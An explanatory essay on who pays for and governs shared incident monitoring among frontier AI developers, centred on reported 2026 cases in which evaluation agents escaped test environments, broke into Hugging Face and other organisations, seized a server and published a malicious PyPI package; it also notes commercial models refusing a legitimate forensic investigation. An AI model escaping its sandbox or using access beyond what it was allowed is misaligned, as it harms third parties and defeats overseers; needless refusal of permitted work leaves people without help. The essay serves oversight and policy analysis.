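# Paying for and governing shared incident monitoring among frontier AI developers

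## What is shared incident monitoring for frontier AI?

Shared incident monitoring is a system that collects signals and reports from several frontier AI developers, analyses them together and warns those affected. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or breaks a safety or security boundary. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. As of December 2026, only pieces of such a system exist, run separately by companies, an industry association, research groups and the editors of public databases. A break-in in July 2026 exposed the gaps between these pieces.

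### The Hugging Face breach

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never meant to release, as agents (models that take many steps on a computer by themselves). OpenAI intended to keep the test environment off the internet, but agents got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for anything that would help them pass the test. Nobody had told them to do this. The evaluation group METR later estimated that about 700 agents took part.

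Hugging Face bore most of the harm. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, though the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced keys, hired forensic specialists, went to the police and advised its users to change their own access tokens. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in late July that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

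Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, but when it disclosed the incident on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had evidence that Hugging Face lacked, and had held some of it for weeks. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the first internal security alert about this evaluation to 27 June and a second to 5 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies connected the intrusion to the evaluation on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, and OpenAI announced the link the next day.

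Others also needed those facts, including the maker of the software the agents had escaped through, the owners of the other accounts, governments, and any developer running similar tests. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI about how the hack had happened.

### One signal, stage by stage

Suppose a shared system had existed, and follow the alert of 27 June through it.

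Developers detect incidents themselves because they hold the logs. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity in the research environment. The cost of detection can be large, and is mostly for computing, plus the engineers who build and tune the monitors. In August, Anthropic discovered an incident from January that its own earlier search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run, and had a model reread the 9.2 million that the first pass picked out. It found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding incidents is expensive.

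The next step is triage, in which someone decides whether the alert matters. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the June activity to the evaluation, saw that agents were using an internal software server as a makeshift message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the communication between agents meant.

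Triage takes skilled people at all hours and research time, since a cautious decision halts an experiment. OpenAI now wants its most severe alerts to page staff day or night, and it expects those staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. More monitoring also produces more alarms. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) expect balancing sensitivity against overload to get harder as systems grow.

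In a shared system, the finding of 5 July would have been reported to a common desk. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the server software, about the flaw. That was the right way to handle the flaw, but a message about a software bug gives other AI developers no reason to check their own agents.

Much of the cost of a report is legal, because lawyers have to settle what the company may disclose, to whom, and how to protect trade secrets and stay within competition law. OpenAI brought in outside counsel, and the security firm CrowdStrike was among the experts who assisted. Making a report useful also takes work. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) noted that in July outsiders still did not know how hard the test environment was to escape, whether similar events had happened before, or how quickly OpenAI had warned those affected. OpenAI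 answered several of these questions in its August report, five weeks after the announcement.

Pooled analysis means comparing evidence from different parties. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the case with a small, improvised version of it, and neither could have been sure alone. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They called Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

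Larger analyses need secure computing, analysts and considerable trust. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked through about 1,300 transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, but still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The $400,000 is one of the few published costs for any stage of this work, and it covers a single incident and excludes salaries.

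The spending did produce a different explanation of events. OpenAI first reported that the agents were looking for test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, which matters to another developer deciding what to guard. Anthropic also revised its account. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures (failures of the model's own conduct). After a longer analysis, it withdrew the claim that its models had simply believed they were in a simulation, and described their reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. First reports are often wrong about causes, so a shared system has to budget for follow-up investigations.

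The July alert was a blog post. Sending a warning takes little work, but getting it to the right person, with enough detail to act on and without showing attackers how to copy the incident, takes staff who keep up contacts and know the material. Anthropic tried to notify three organisations that its models had broken into, and three days later it had still not reached one of the three.

A warning is most useful when it leads other developers to find and correct their own problems, but those developers have to do the work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company responded to OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. The two organisations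 it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

A warning on 5 July would have brought that review forward by more than two weeks. It would not have prevented the earliest of Anthropic's breaches, which dated from January and April, but the victims would have learned of them sooner. It is less clear whether a warning would have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI already had the information and restarted the tests, so a warning would have helped only if someone outside the company had found the information more alarming.

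### Sharing, reporting and response

People use three terms for this work almost interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have exchanged safety information since a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) tries to distinguish the terms as follows.

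| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a qualifying event, within a set time | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many ways | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who | Developers, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

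The Forum's exchange is of the first kind and is deliberately narrow. Members share vulnerabilities, threats to their models, and evidence of dangerous capabilities, and they may use what they receive only for safety and security. The brief says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms but gives no examples.

Confusing these tools causes practical problems. If joining a sharing group can trigger a duty to report, companies will share less. A duty to report also doesn't give anyone the ability to respond, which includes having tools that were tested beforehand. Hugging Face needed a strong AI model to sort through more than 17,000 logged actions by an intruder, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It finished the work with a model it could run on its own machines.

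The Forum's advice on near misses is more contested. It would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, because it argues that broad reporting triggers bury serious signals under trivial ones. This is convenient for its members, who would be doing the reporting, but the worry about volume is real. However, the June alert had harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and neither had even the server takeover, which dated from 26 June and which responders discovered only on 5 July. Under the Forum's proposal, OpenAI would probably have shared these incidents only if its staff had thought them worth sharing, and the staff had underrated them.

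Arnold and Llerena doubt that existing state laws clearly required a report even of the Hugging Face breach. They would ask for brief reports of surprising events and security failures before any harm occurs, and keep the heavier paperwork for a narrower class of events. That seems the better rule, given the July evidence. But much depends on how many alerts like June's a frontier developer handles in a month, which outsiders have no good way to find out.

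### Public databases and private records

Most publicly available information about AI incidents comes from databases that outside editors compile. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on reputable news media. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also take submissions from the public. All three depend on someone noticing an event and talking about it.

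The summer's test breaches show how much that leaves out. Anthropic's incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for several developers. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry dated 10 August, has an AI-generated summary that lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the developers whose models had reached outside systems during Irregular's tests. The list omits Google, although Irregular had told Google at the end of July that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had broken the story. Google had informed the three companies but saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly, because the model had done no damage. Irregular declined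 to tell The Record whether the flaw had affected any other clients.

Incident records based on news reports also repeat reporters' mistakes. The Irish Times article links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI's technical report attributes the breach to an internal evaluation.

A system fed from developers' private records would hold the transcripts, network logs and internal alerts in which these events first appeared. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) examines how much outsiders can learn from open sources such as chat logs that users post, public code repositories and procurement records. It argues that the effort is worthwhile, but finds that many of the most telling traces are proprietary and that open sources alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with much confidence. The paper, dated 23 June 2026, also says that nobody had confirmed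 a real-world case of AI systems escaping human control. Several of the test breaches had already happened by then and were recorded in company files, though it is debatable whether they count as such cases.

Private records also miss incidents. A developer finds only what it searches for, as Anthropic's missed January incident shows, and it may never learn of harm that surfaces in a customer's product or is spread thinly across many people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect them. Their definition of monitoring covers only systems already in use, so it would exclude every breach described above, all of which happened during testing. A shared system would need the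 developers' logs, a way for outsiders to submit complaints, and coverage that starts before release.

METR has begun to fill part of the gap. It has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, and it wants the companies to keep such records systematically themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

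### Rivalry and excludability

Who should pay for a good depends partly on whether one person's use leaves less for others, and on whether people who have not paid can be kept from using it. A street lamp is non-rival, because one person walking home by its light leaves no less of it for the next. It is also non-excludable, because the householders who paid for it have no practical way to keep its light from a neighbour who paid nothing. Economists call a good with both properties a public good. If the lamp stood in a courtyard with a locked gate, it would be a club good, because the residents could shut out anyone who had not paid for a key but would still not use up one another's light. A sandwich is both rival and excludable, since whoever eats it leaves none for anybody else and the shop can refuse to hand it over without payment.

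## Which parts of incident monitoring are public goods?

Shared incident monitoring is only partly a public good, because its products differ in rivalry and excludability. These products include a developer's logs and the prevention of breaches.

| Layer | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's raw logs | Not as files, but sharing can cost the owner its secrets | Yes | Private in practice |
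| Pooled analysis and confidential alerts | No | Yes | Club good |
| A published warning | No, unless attackers can use it | No | Public good |
| Harm averted and public trust preserved | No | No | Public good |

### From private logs to public warnings

Raw logs are private because the developer that owns them decides who reads them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face went to the police in July, the records that could have identified the intruder were on OpenAI's machines. Reading a log doesn't use it up, as consuming a typical private good would, but the owner still loses something by sharing it. Reading it takes computing power and analysts' hours, which are rival, and a competitor who read it might learn a good deal about unreleased models.

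Pooled analysis and confidential alerts are club goods. A current example is alerts about distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about distillation attempts that violate their terms of service, especially by Chinese competitors. If Google spots a suspicious pattern and shares a description of it, OpenAI can use the description and Google can still use it too. Outsiders are excluded because a distiller who read the alert would change its method.

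The example shows that competitors can run such a club, but it is an easy case because the threat comes from outside and reportedly costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, and because no member has to admit a failure of its own. Members would find it much harder to send an alert about an escaped agent.

Many people who want more sharing seem to want a club good, available only to members. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere what would most improve AI security. The experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. But they wanted dedicated, trusted systems connecting AI companies, other industries and government, which would widen the membership but still exclude outsiders.

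Anyone could read OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. OpenAI said it was publishing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The announcement also reached Anthropic, a direct competitor, whose own review began with it, as Gold reported in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic paid nothing for the warning, and OpenAI could not have kept Anthropic from reading it while publishing it to everyone else.

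Preventing harm benefits people who never see a warning. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026). Nobody could have identified those systems beforehand. When Anthropic repairs its testing arrangements, it protects other systems like them, but it can't charge their owners because it doesn't know who they are.

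### The case for non-excludability

The PyPI incident illustrates how third parties are safer whenever any developer fixes a flaw, which is half of the argument that nobody can be shut out of the benefits. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to hold AI training data, contains an early version of this argument. Anyone can benefit from the safe operation of an AI system without paying, and there is no limit on how many people can benefit. Developers therefore have a reason to free ride on one another's safety work.

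The proposal adds that this depends on how safety affects what consumers do. If customers will pay more for a safer model, the developer recovers part of its spending. That works less well for incidents, because the victims are often not customers. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, similarly argues that much of the benefit of a firm's security precautions goes to its partners, its sector and other users of the same networks. His group has an interest in this argument because it wants government incentives in return for better security, but the reasoning seems sound.

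The other half is about trust, because regulators and the public may lose trust in all developers when one has an accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, draws the lesson from history that a few prominent incidents anywhere can keep everyone from enjoying a technology's benefits. It concludes that even competitors should share some safety information.

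The chemical industry provides decent evidence for this. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how the share prices of companies not at fault changed in the five days after a chemical accident. Before the gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984, an average accident cost other firms in the same industry about 0.3% of their value. After Bhopal, the figure rose to about 1.1%. The loss became negligible after the American industry set up Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme.

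Membership of the programme made no detectable difference to how well a company was protected. What mattered was whether the company that had the accident was a member. Firms outside the programme therefore seem to have enjoyed the calmer market that members paid for, as one would expect if trust is non-excludable. (Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing there is none.)

However, Barnett and King note that researchers had found no evidence that several such programmes reduced their members' harmful practices. An industry can apparently regain trust without becoming much safer. This matters for AI monitoring because the table puts trust and safety in the same row, and companies might pay for trust while neglecting safety.

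The evidence on AI itself is thinner. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with about 1,400 people in total. Participants read about an office assistant that either did its job or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, misconduct by a chatbot lowered people's moral opinion of chatbot assistants generally, and misconduct by a human did the same for human assistants. In the second, the assistant had a name and participants judged AIs or humans as a whole. Misconduct by the AI still lowered their opinion of AIs, but misconduct by the human no longer lowered their opinion of humans. These results support the idea of a shared reputation, though the story was fictional and the experiments measured moral judgements, not whether customers would leave or legislators would act.

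*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's closed models, but the accident put developers of open-weight models on the defensive. It also put Hugging Face, the victim, on the defensive, because its business is hosting open-weight models.

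This is easy to overstate. Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that the White House was already working on a voluntary framework for advanced models under an executive order from June, so the July breach cannot have started that effort. A developer may also gain customers from a competitor's accident. In the chemical data, the shared damage outweighed any such gain, but AI developers compete more directly for the same few large contracts, so the balance could be different.

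### Selling the warning

All of this assumes that somebody publishes warnings, but a sceptic can reply that they are as easy to sell as any other information. Computer security firms have sold them for more than twenty years. In the early 2000s, iDefense began paying researchers who found software flaws and passing the details to its subscribers. Under the older arrangement, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) took reports from volunteers and published free advisories.

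*Market for Software Vulnerabilities* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares the two with a mathematical model. Users differ in how much they would lose in an attack, and each subscribes only if the loss it expects to avoid exceeds the fee. Suppose the fee is $1,000 and a subscription gives a 50% chance of preventing an attack. A company that would lose $10,000 expects to save $5,000, so it subscribes. A company that would lose $1,500 expects to save only $750, so it goes unprotected, even though adding it to the mailing list would cost almost nothing.

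Once its subscribers are protected, the seller also gains if the flaw leaks to attackers, because attacks on everyone else make a subscription more valuable. Kannan and Telang found that a market in which the seller could leak flaws was almost always worse for society than free advisories. Banning leaks helped, but even then the market was better than free advisories only under certain conditions.

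Markets had one advantage, since paying researchers encouraged them to find flaws before attackers did. Kannan and Telang therefore considered a publicly funded body that paid for discoveries and then warned everyone for free. In their model, such a body always did better than the market.

I think the result about exclusion carries over to AI incidents, because it requires only a warning that is cheap to copy and some users who won't pay for it.

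The result about rewards is less certain. The party that finds an AI incident is usually the developer whose own system failed, so a bounty would have to cover the cost of the search and also outweigh the developer's embarrassment and legal risk.

A warning is excludable until someone publishes it, but excluding people leaves them exposed when warning them too would cost almost nothing. If an alert on 5 July had gone only to the Frontier Model Forum's six members, it would not have reached Hugging Face, which isn't one of them.

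### When attackers read the warning

Some warnings are worth holding back because attackers can read them too. For this reason, CERT told a software maker about a flaw and allowed time for a repair before issuing an advisory. Defenders can all use the same warning, but it can become less useful to them, or even harmful, if even one attacker reads it.

A warning about a repairable flaw should start as a club good, shared only among members, and become a public good once a repair exists. OpenAI's private message to JFrog about JFrog's server software fits this pattern. Distillation alerts may have to stay among members permanently, because no single repair ends the problem.

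Other warnings are of little use to an attacker. Criminals could exploit almost nothing in the bare news that agents had got out of a test environment, but it was enough for Anthropic to begin its review almost five weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. Developers can often immediately announce what happened and explain later how it happened. When they can, the need to keep the method secret is a poor reason to withhold news of the event.

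### Sum, best shot and weakest link

How much of a public good people supply depends partly on how their contributions combine. Economists traditionally added contributions together, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out two other possibilities. Suppose three developers put in 8, 5 and 1 units of effort. Under the sum rule, everyone gets 14 units of the good. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, so everyone gets 8, and under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, so everyone gets 1.

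Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. Their strength may depend on the builders' total labour, on the height of the wall at its lowest point or, if the city has several walls, on the height of the highest one.

Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall furthest short under best shot, where the largest contribution sets the level of the good, because everyone can hope that someone else will make it. The shortfall is much milder under weakest link, where the smallest contribution sets the level, because nobody can make up for another's missing contribution. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in the laboratory, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

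Detection mostly follows the sum rule. Each developer can search only its own logs, so each search adds incidents that nobody else could have found. Detection comes closer to best shot when developers share a supplier. Anthropic told Irregular about its three incidents on 27 July, and by the end of the month Irregular had told Google about Gemini's. One developer's search seems to have been enough to expose a problem at another.

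Analysis is nearer to best shot. Once a capable team has worked out why the agents behaved as they did, every developer can use the explanation, and several shallower studies of the same event add little. METR's finding about the agents' motives is as useful to Google as to OpenAI, which supplied the computing credit. The fit is imperfect, because OpenAI's first explanation was wrong and a second team had to correct it. But if Hirshleifer is right that voluntary effort falls furthest short for best-shot goods, the case for common funding is stronger for analysis than for detection.

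Which rule applies to correction depends on the size of the danger. The sum rule fits breaches like July's fairly well, because each repaired test environment prevents its own break-ins whatever other developers do. If a single escaped agent could do irreparable damage, the weakest-link rule would apply, because the public's safety would depend on the least careful developer. Reputation may also follow the weakest-link rule. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a weakest-link good.

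Hirshleifer's milder shortfall is less reassuring for frontier developers because their resources differ enormously. Varian finds that voluntary effort can reach the ideal level under the weakest-link rule if all parties are identical. When their costs differ, the party with the highest costs relative to its benefits sets the level for everyone, and adding more parties makes the system less reliable. If the weakest-link rule applies here, a dollar spent helping the least prepared developer could improve safety more than another dollar spent on the best prepared.

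### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AI. The paper, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partners in several countries, considers whether AI safety belongs in the same category as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. It concludes that the label "public good" suits the outcome better than the means of producing it. Safe and reliable AI systems benefit everyone, but the technical tools behind them may be excludable, and the computing power, money and skilled people are both excludable and rival.

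Blomquist and colleagues see strong public-good features in incident response procedures, since one organisation can copy another's without weakening them. They also put monitoring systems under the weakest-link rule, by analogy with disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can start anywhere. The analogy is a good argument for wide coverage, but it is less convincing for analysis, because a country with no monitoring of its own can still use an explanation that someone else has published. They list the classification of monitoring systems among their open research questions.

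Their case for non-excludability is weaker for monitoring than for safety in general, because it rests partly on how research spreads. A company may protect a new safety technique for a while, but AI researchers usually publish, so the knowledge eventually reaches the rest of the field. Companies don't usually publish incident records, as Google's silence about Gemini's break-ins shows. Delays in sharing incident findings also do more harm. A safety technique is still useful if it becomes public a year later, but the findings of 5 July would have been most useful to Hugging Face in the six days before the break-in.

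Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer also tends to make it more capable, so sharing it helps competitors or hostile states. They count some monitoring tools and incident response procedures as work that developers can separate from capabilities, which removes one reason to keep them secret. However, the full transcript of a successful break-in would still show others how to carry one out.

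They also worry that calling safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and states. Companies might also invest less if they were expected to share their results while bearing the costs. The concern about responsibility seems especially serious for monitoring. Unlike carbon dioxide, which comes from countless sources, an AI incident usually begins in the systems of one identifiable developer, which is often the only party able to see it. The public-good argument supports common funding for analysis and for warnings that anyone can read, but it is a poor reason for others to pay a developer to read its own logs. OpenAI's staff already had the June alert, and they would still have had to decide how to respond to it if a common fund had existed.

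## Who pays for AI incident monitoring now?

Developers almost certainly pay for most AI incident monitoring, which they do on their own systems, and they do not publish what it costs. The organizations that pool or publish information have much less money or spend most of it on other work.

| Body | Latest public figure | Who pays | Part that could count as incident monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
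| Frontier Model Forum | $3.0 million in the year to June 2025 | Six member companies | Some, amount unpublished |
| AI Safety Fund | About $12 million in total since 2023 | Four developers and four philanthropic donors | None directly |
| AI Incident Database | $650,000 in two known grants | Foundations, sponsors and individual donors | Nearly all, from public reports |
| OECD incident monitor | No separate figure | Governments, through the OECD | All, from news reports |
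| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra in the autumn 2026 budget | UK taxpayers | Probably little, amount unpublished |

### The Frontier Model Forum's accounts

Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2.0 million in the year to June 2024 and $3.0 million in the following year. These sums cover all of the Forum's work. Besides the information exchange, it has workstreams on biological risk, cyber risk, AI system security, and companies' safety frameworks, and it publishes guidance on all four.

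The most detailed public accounts are in the Forum's first US tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024. Siviq, a website that republishes non-profits' filings, has no later return. The Forum took in $2.0 million in dues that year, spent $1,026,420 and kept the rest. It had few staff to pay, because its executive director started in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024.

Legal fees came to $202,278, about a fifth of the spending and two and a half times the wages of all staff other than the executive director. The return does not itemise the legal work. The Forum says it spent the year drafting its founding documents and policies, which probably explains much of the bill. Its lawyers may also have begun work on the information-sharing agreement.

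Members signed that agreement in March 2025, nine months after the year covered by the return ended. The $1.03 million is therefore roughly what it cost to start an industry association, and a poor guide to the cost of running an exchange.

For the following year, the Forum has published only percentages. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in one of the two years and 61% in the other, and most of the rest went on administration. If the Forum spent its entire $3.0 million in the second year, and 61% of that on programmes, its programmes cost about $1.8 million. An even split between the four workstreams and the exchange would give the exchange a little under $400,000. The even split is a guess, and the true figure could be well above or below that, particularly if the Forum counts legal work on the exchange as administration.

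The Forum calls July 2023 to June 2024 its 2023 year on its tax return, but its annual report appears to call the same twelve months 2024. The dues match, at $2.0 million. The report also breaks down spending for 2025, and the executive director's annual letter came out in December 2025. A year ending in June 2026 would have been only half over by then, which suggests that the report's 2025 year ended in June 2025.

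In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page still listed no newer annual report, so the public figures stop a year before the Hugging Face breach. The exchange may have grown since then. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier developers that are not members. The Forum did not give a budget or a count of alerts, or say whether those non-members would pay.

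This makes it hard to judge the Forum's advice to governments. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a US House subcommittee by the Forum's executive director, urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. Building on relationships that already work may well be faster, but outsiders cannot compare the Forum's channel with an alternative without knowing what it costs or how much passes through it.

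### What each member seems to pay

The Forum took in $2.0 million with its four founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and $3.0 million with six members. A flat fee of $500,000 per member would match both totals.

The dates are consistent with a flat fee too. The Frontier Model Forum announced on 20 May 2024, about six weeks before its financial year ended, that Amazon and Meta were joining, but it did not announce when they would begin to pay. Dues for that year came to exactly $2.0 million, so if the fee was flat, the two newcomers would have started paying in the year beginning in July. The tax return also shows that the Forum was owed exactly $500,000 on 30 June 2024, which looks like one member's unpaid fee.

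The flat fee is still an inference, because the totals are round numbers and other arrangements would match them. In the second year, for instance, the founders could have paid $600,000 each and the newcomers $300,000. But the founders' fees would then have risen just as the newcomers got a discount, and a flat fee is a simpler explanation.

Frontier Model Forum members must promise financial support for at least three years, according to a mid-2025 copy of the Forum's *Membership* page. For Amazon and Meta, that period would end around mid-2027. If the same term applied to the founders from July 2023, they have been free to stop paying since July 2026.

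The page doesn't list a price, so a developer has to write to the Forum to ask. Other industry bodies are more open about their fees. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation project, publishes its full fee table, which ranges from $5,000 a year for the smallest companies to $370,000 for the top tier.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has more money, but it pays for research. The Forum's four founding members announced it in October 2023 with philanthropic support from Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. It began with just over $10 million, and the Forum now gives the total as $12 million without saying how much came from the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) described its main purpose as developing new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities.

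The grants have followed that plan. A first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second, in late 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. The test helps a developer assess what its model could do, but it doesn't track what the model has done since release.

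The closest project to incident monitoring is one by Apollo Research, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists in the second round. Apollo is building "black box" monitors, which work without access to a model's internals, to detect scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues aims its users did not give it. Developers might one day use these monitors to catch incidents like those of last summer. The grant pays for building them, but somebody else would have to pay to run them on live systems and investigate what they flagged.

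The fund is also running down. The Frontier Model Forum has allocated more than $10 million, which should leave less than $2 million, and it has reserved the remainder for narrow research projects, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page. The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Research grants can survive a change like that, but it would be more dangerous for a service that has to answer an alert the same day.

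### The public databases

The AI Incident Database has continuous costs but irregular income. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), a January 2026 appeal for money, describes eight years of work on a tight budget. Hosting costs jumped in December 2025, when traffic outgrew the database's free capacity. In November 2025 alone, users downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times.

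Two grants for maintaining the database are on record. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $100,000 in early 2023, and Cause IQ, which compiles information about non-profits, lists $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation. Over eight years, the two would average about $80,000 a year, which might cover one modest salary. The database also takes individual donations, and its true income is higher by an unknown amount. The Digital Safety Research Institute has announced a partnership to improve the database (*DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*).

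The Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit that owns the database, reported no revenue and no expenses for 2023, so its tax returns don't show what the work cost. Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative* page quotes an explanation from one return that the expenses appear in the accounts of the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that handles the Collaborative's money.

McGregor doubts that philanthropy is suited to maintaining a project like this. Some foundations evidently disagree, since both recorded grants paid for maintenance, but neither gave the database a lasting income.

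The database is therefore trying sponsorship. It has offered a one-year trial to companies that sell AI safety and compliance services, led by Trustible. Sponsors get early and guaranteed access to incident data and a direct say in how the database develops. The public can still read the database, but a small part of its value becomes a club good, available only to sponsors.

Sponsorship is awkward because these companies gain customers when incidents frighten people. McGregor presents this as a selling point, and notes that searching Google for the database's web address brings up a full page of ads that companies paid for. They were already profiting from the database's audience without paying for its upkeep. In the trial, they are asked to contribute, but the developers whose systems appear in the records are not.

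The OECD's monitor has steadier funding, since governments fund the organisation and the monitor is part of its work on AI. The monitor's cost is not published separately. Nearly all spending on either database counts as incident monitoring, but neither budget pays for access to developers' logs.

### Government money

Governments spend far more than the Forum does, mostly on testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute examines the most powerful models before their release. On 24 October 2026, the government announced another £120 million (roughly $160 million) for the institute, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. That is more than fifty times the Forum's latest known annual revenue.

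The comparison overstates the institute's annual budget if the £120 million has to last several years, and neither the newspaper nor techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) gives the period. The share that goes to incidents is also unknown. If it were a twentieth, the institute would have £6 million for incidents. Spent in a single year, that would be more than double the Forum's whole revenue. Spread over four years, it would be £1.5 million a year, about two-thirds of the Forum's revenue.

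Testing before release overlaps with incident monitoring. An institute that sees an agent break out of a test environment has found an incident, and it may be the first outsider to know. But testers see only the versions and situations they test. They would not have known about the June alert in OpenAI's research environment unless OpenAI had told them.

The £120 million is part of a package of at least £415 million for AI security, according to techUK, a trade association that had asked for more money for the institute. The package also includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for the first phase of a national cyber shield and £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre. Judging by its name, the vulnerability centre may come closest to a warning service, though one for software weaknesses in general. Nothing in techUK's breakdown is specifically for AI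 incidents.

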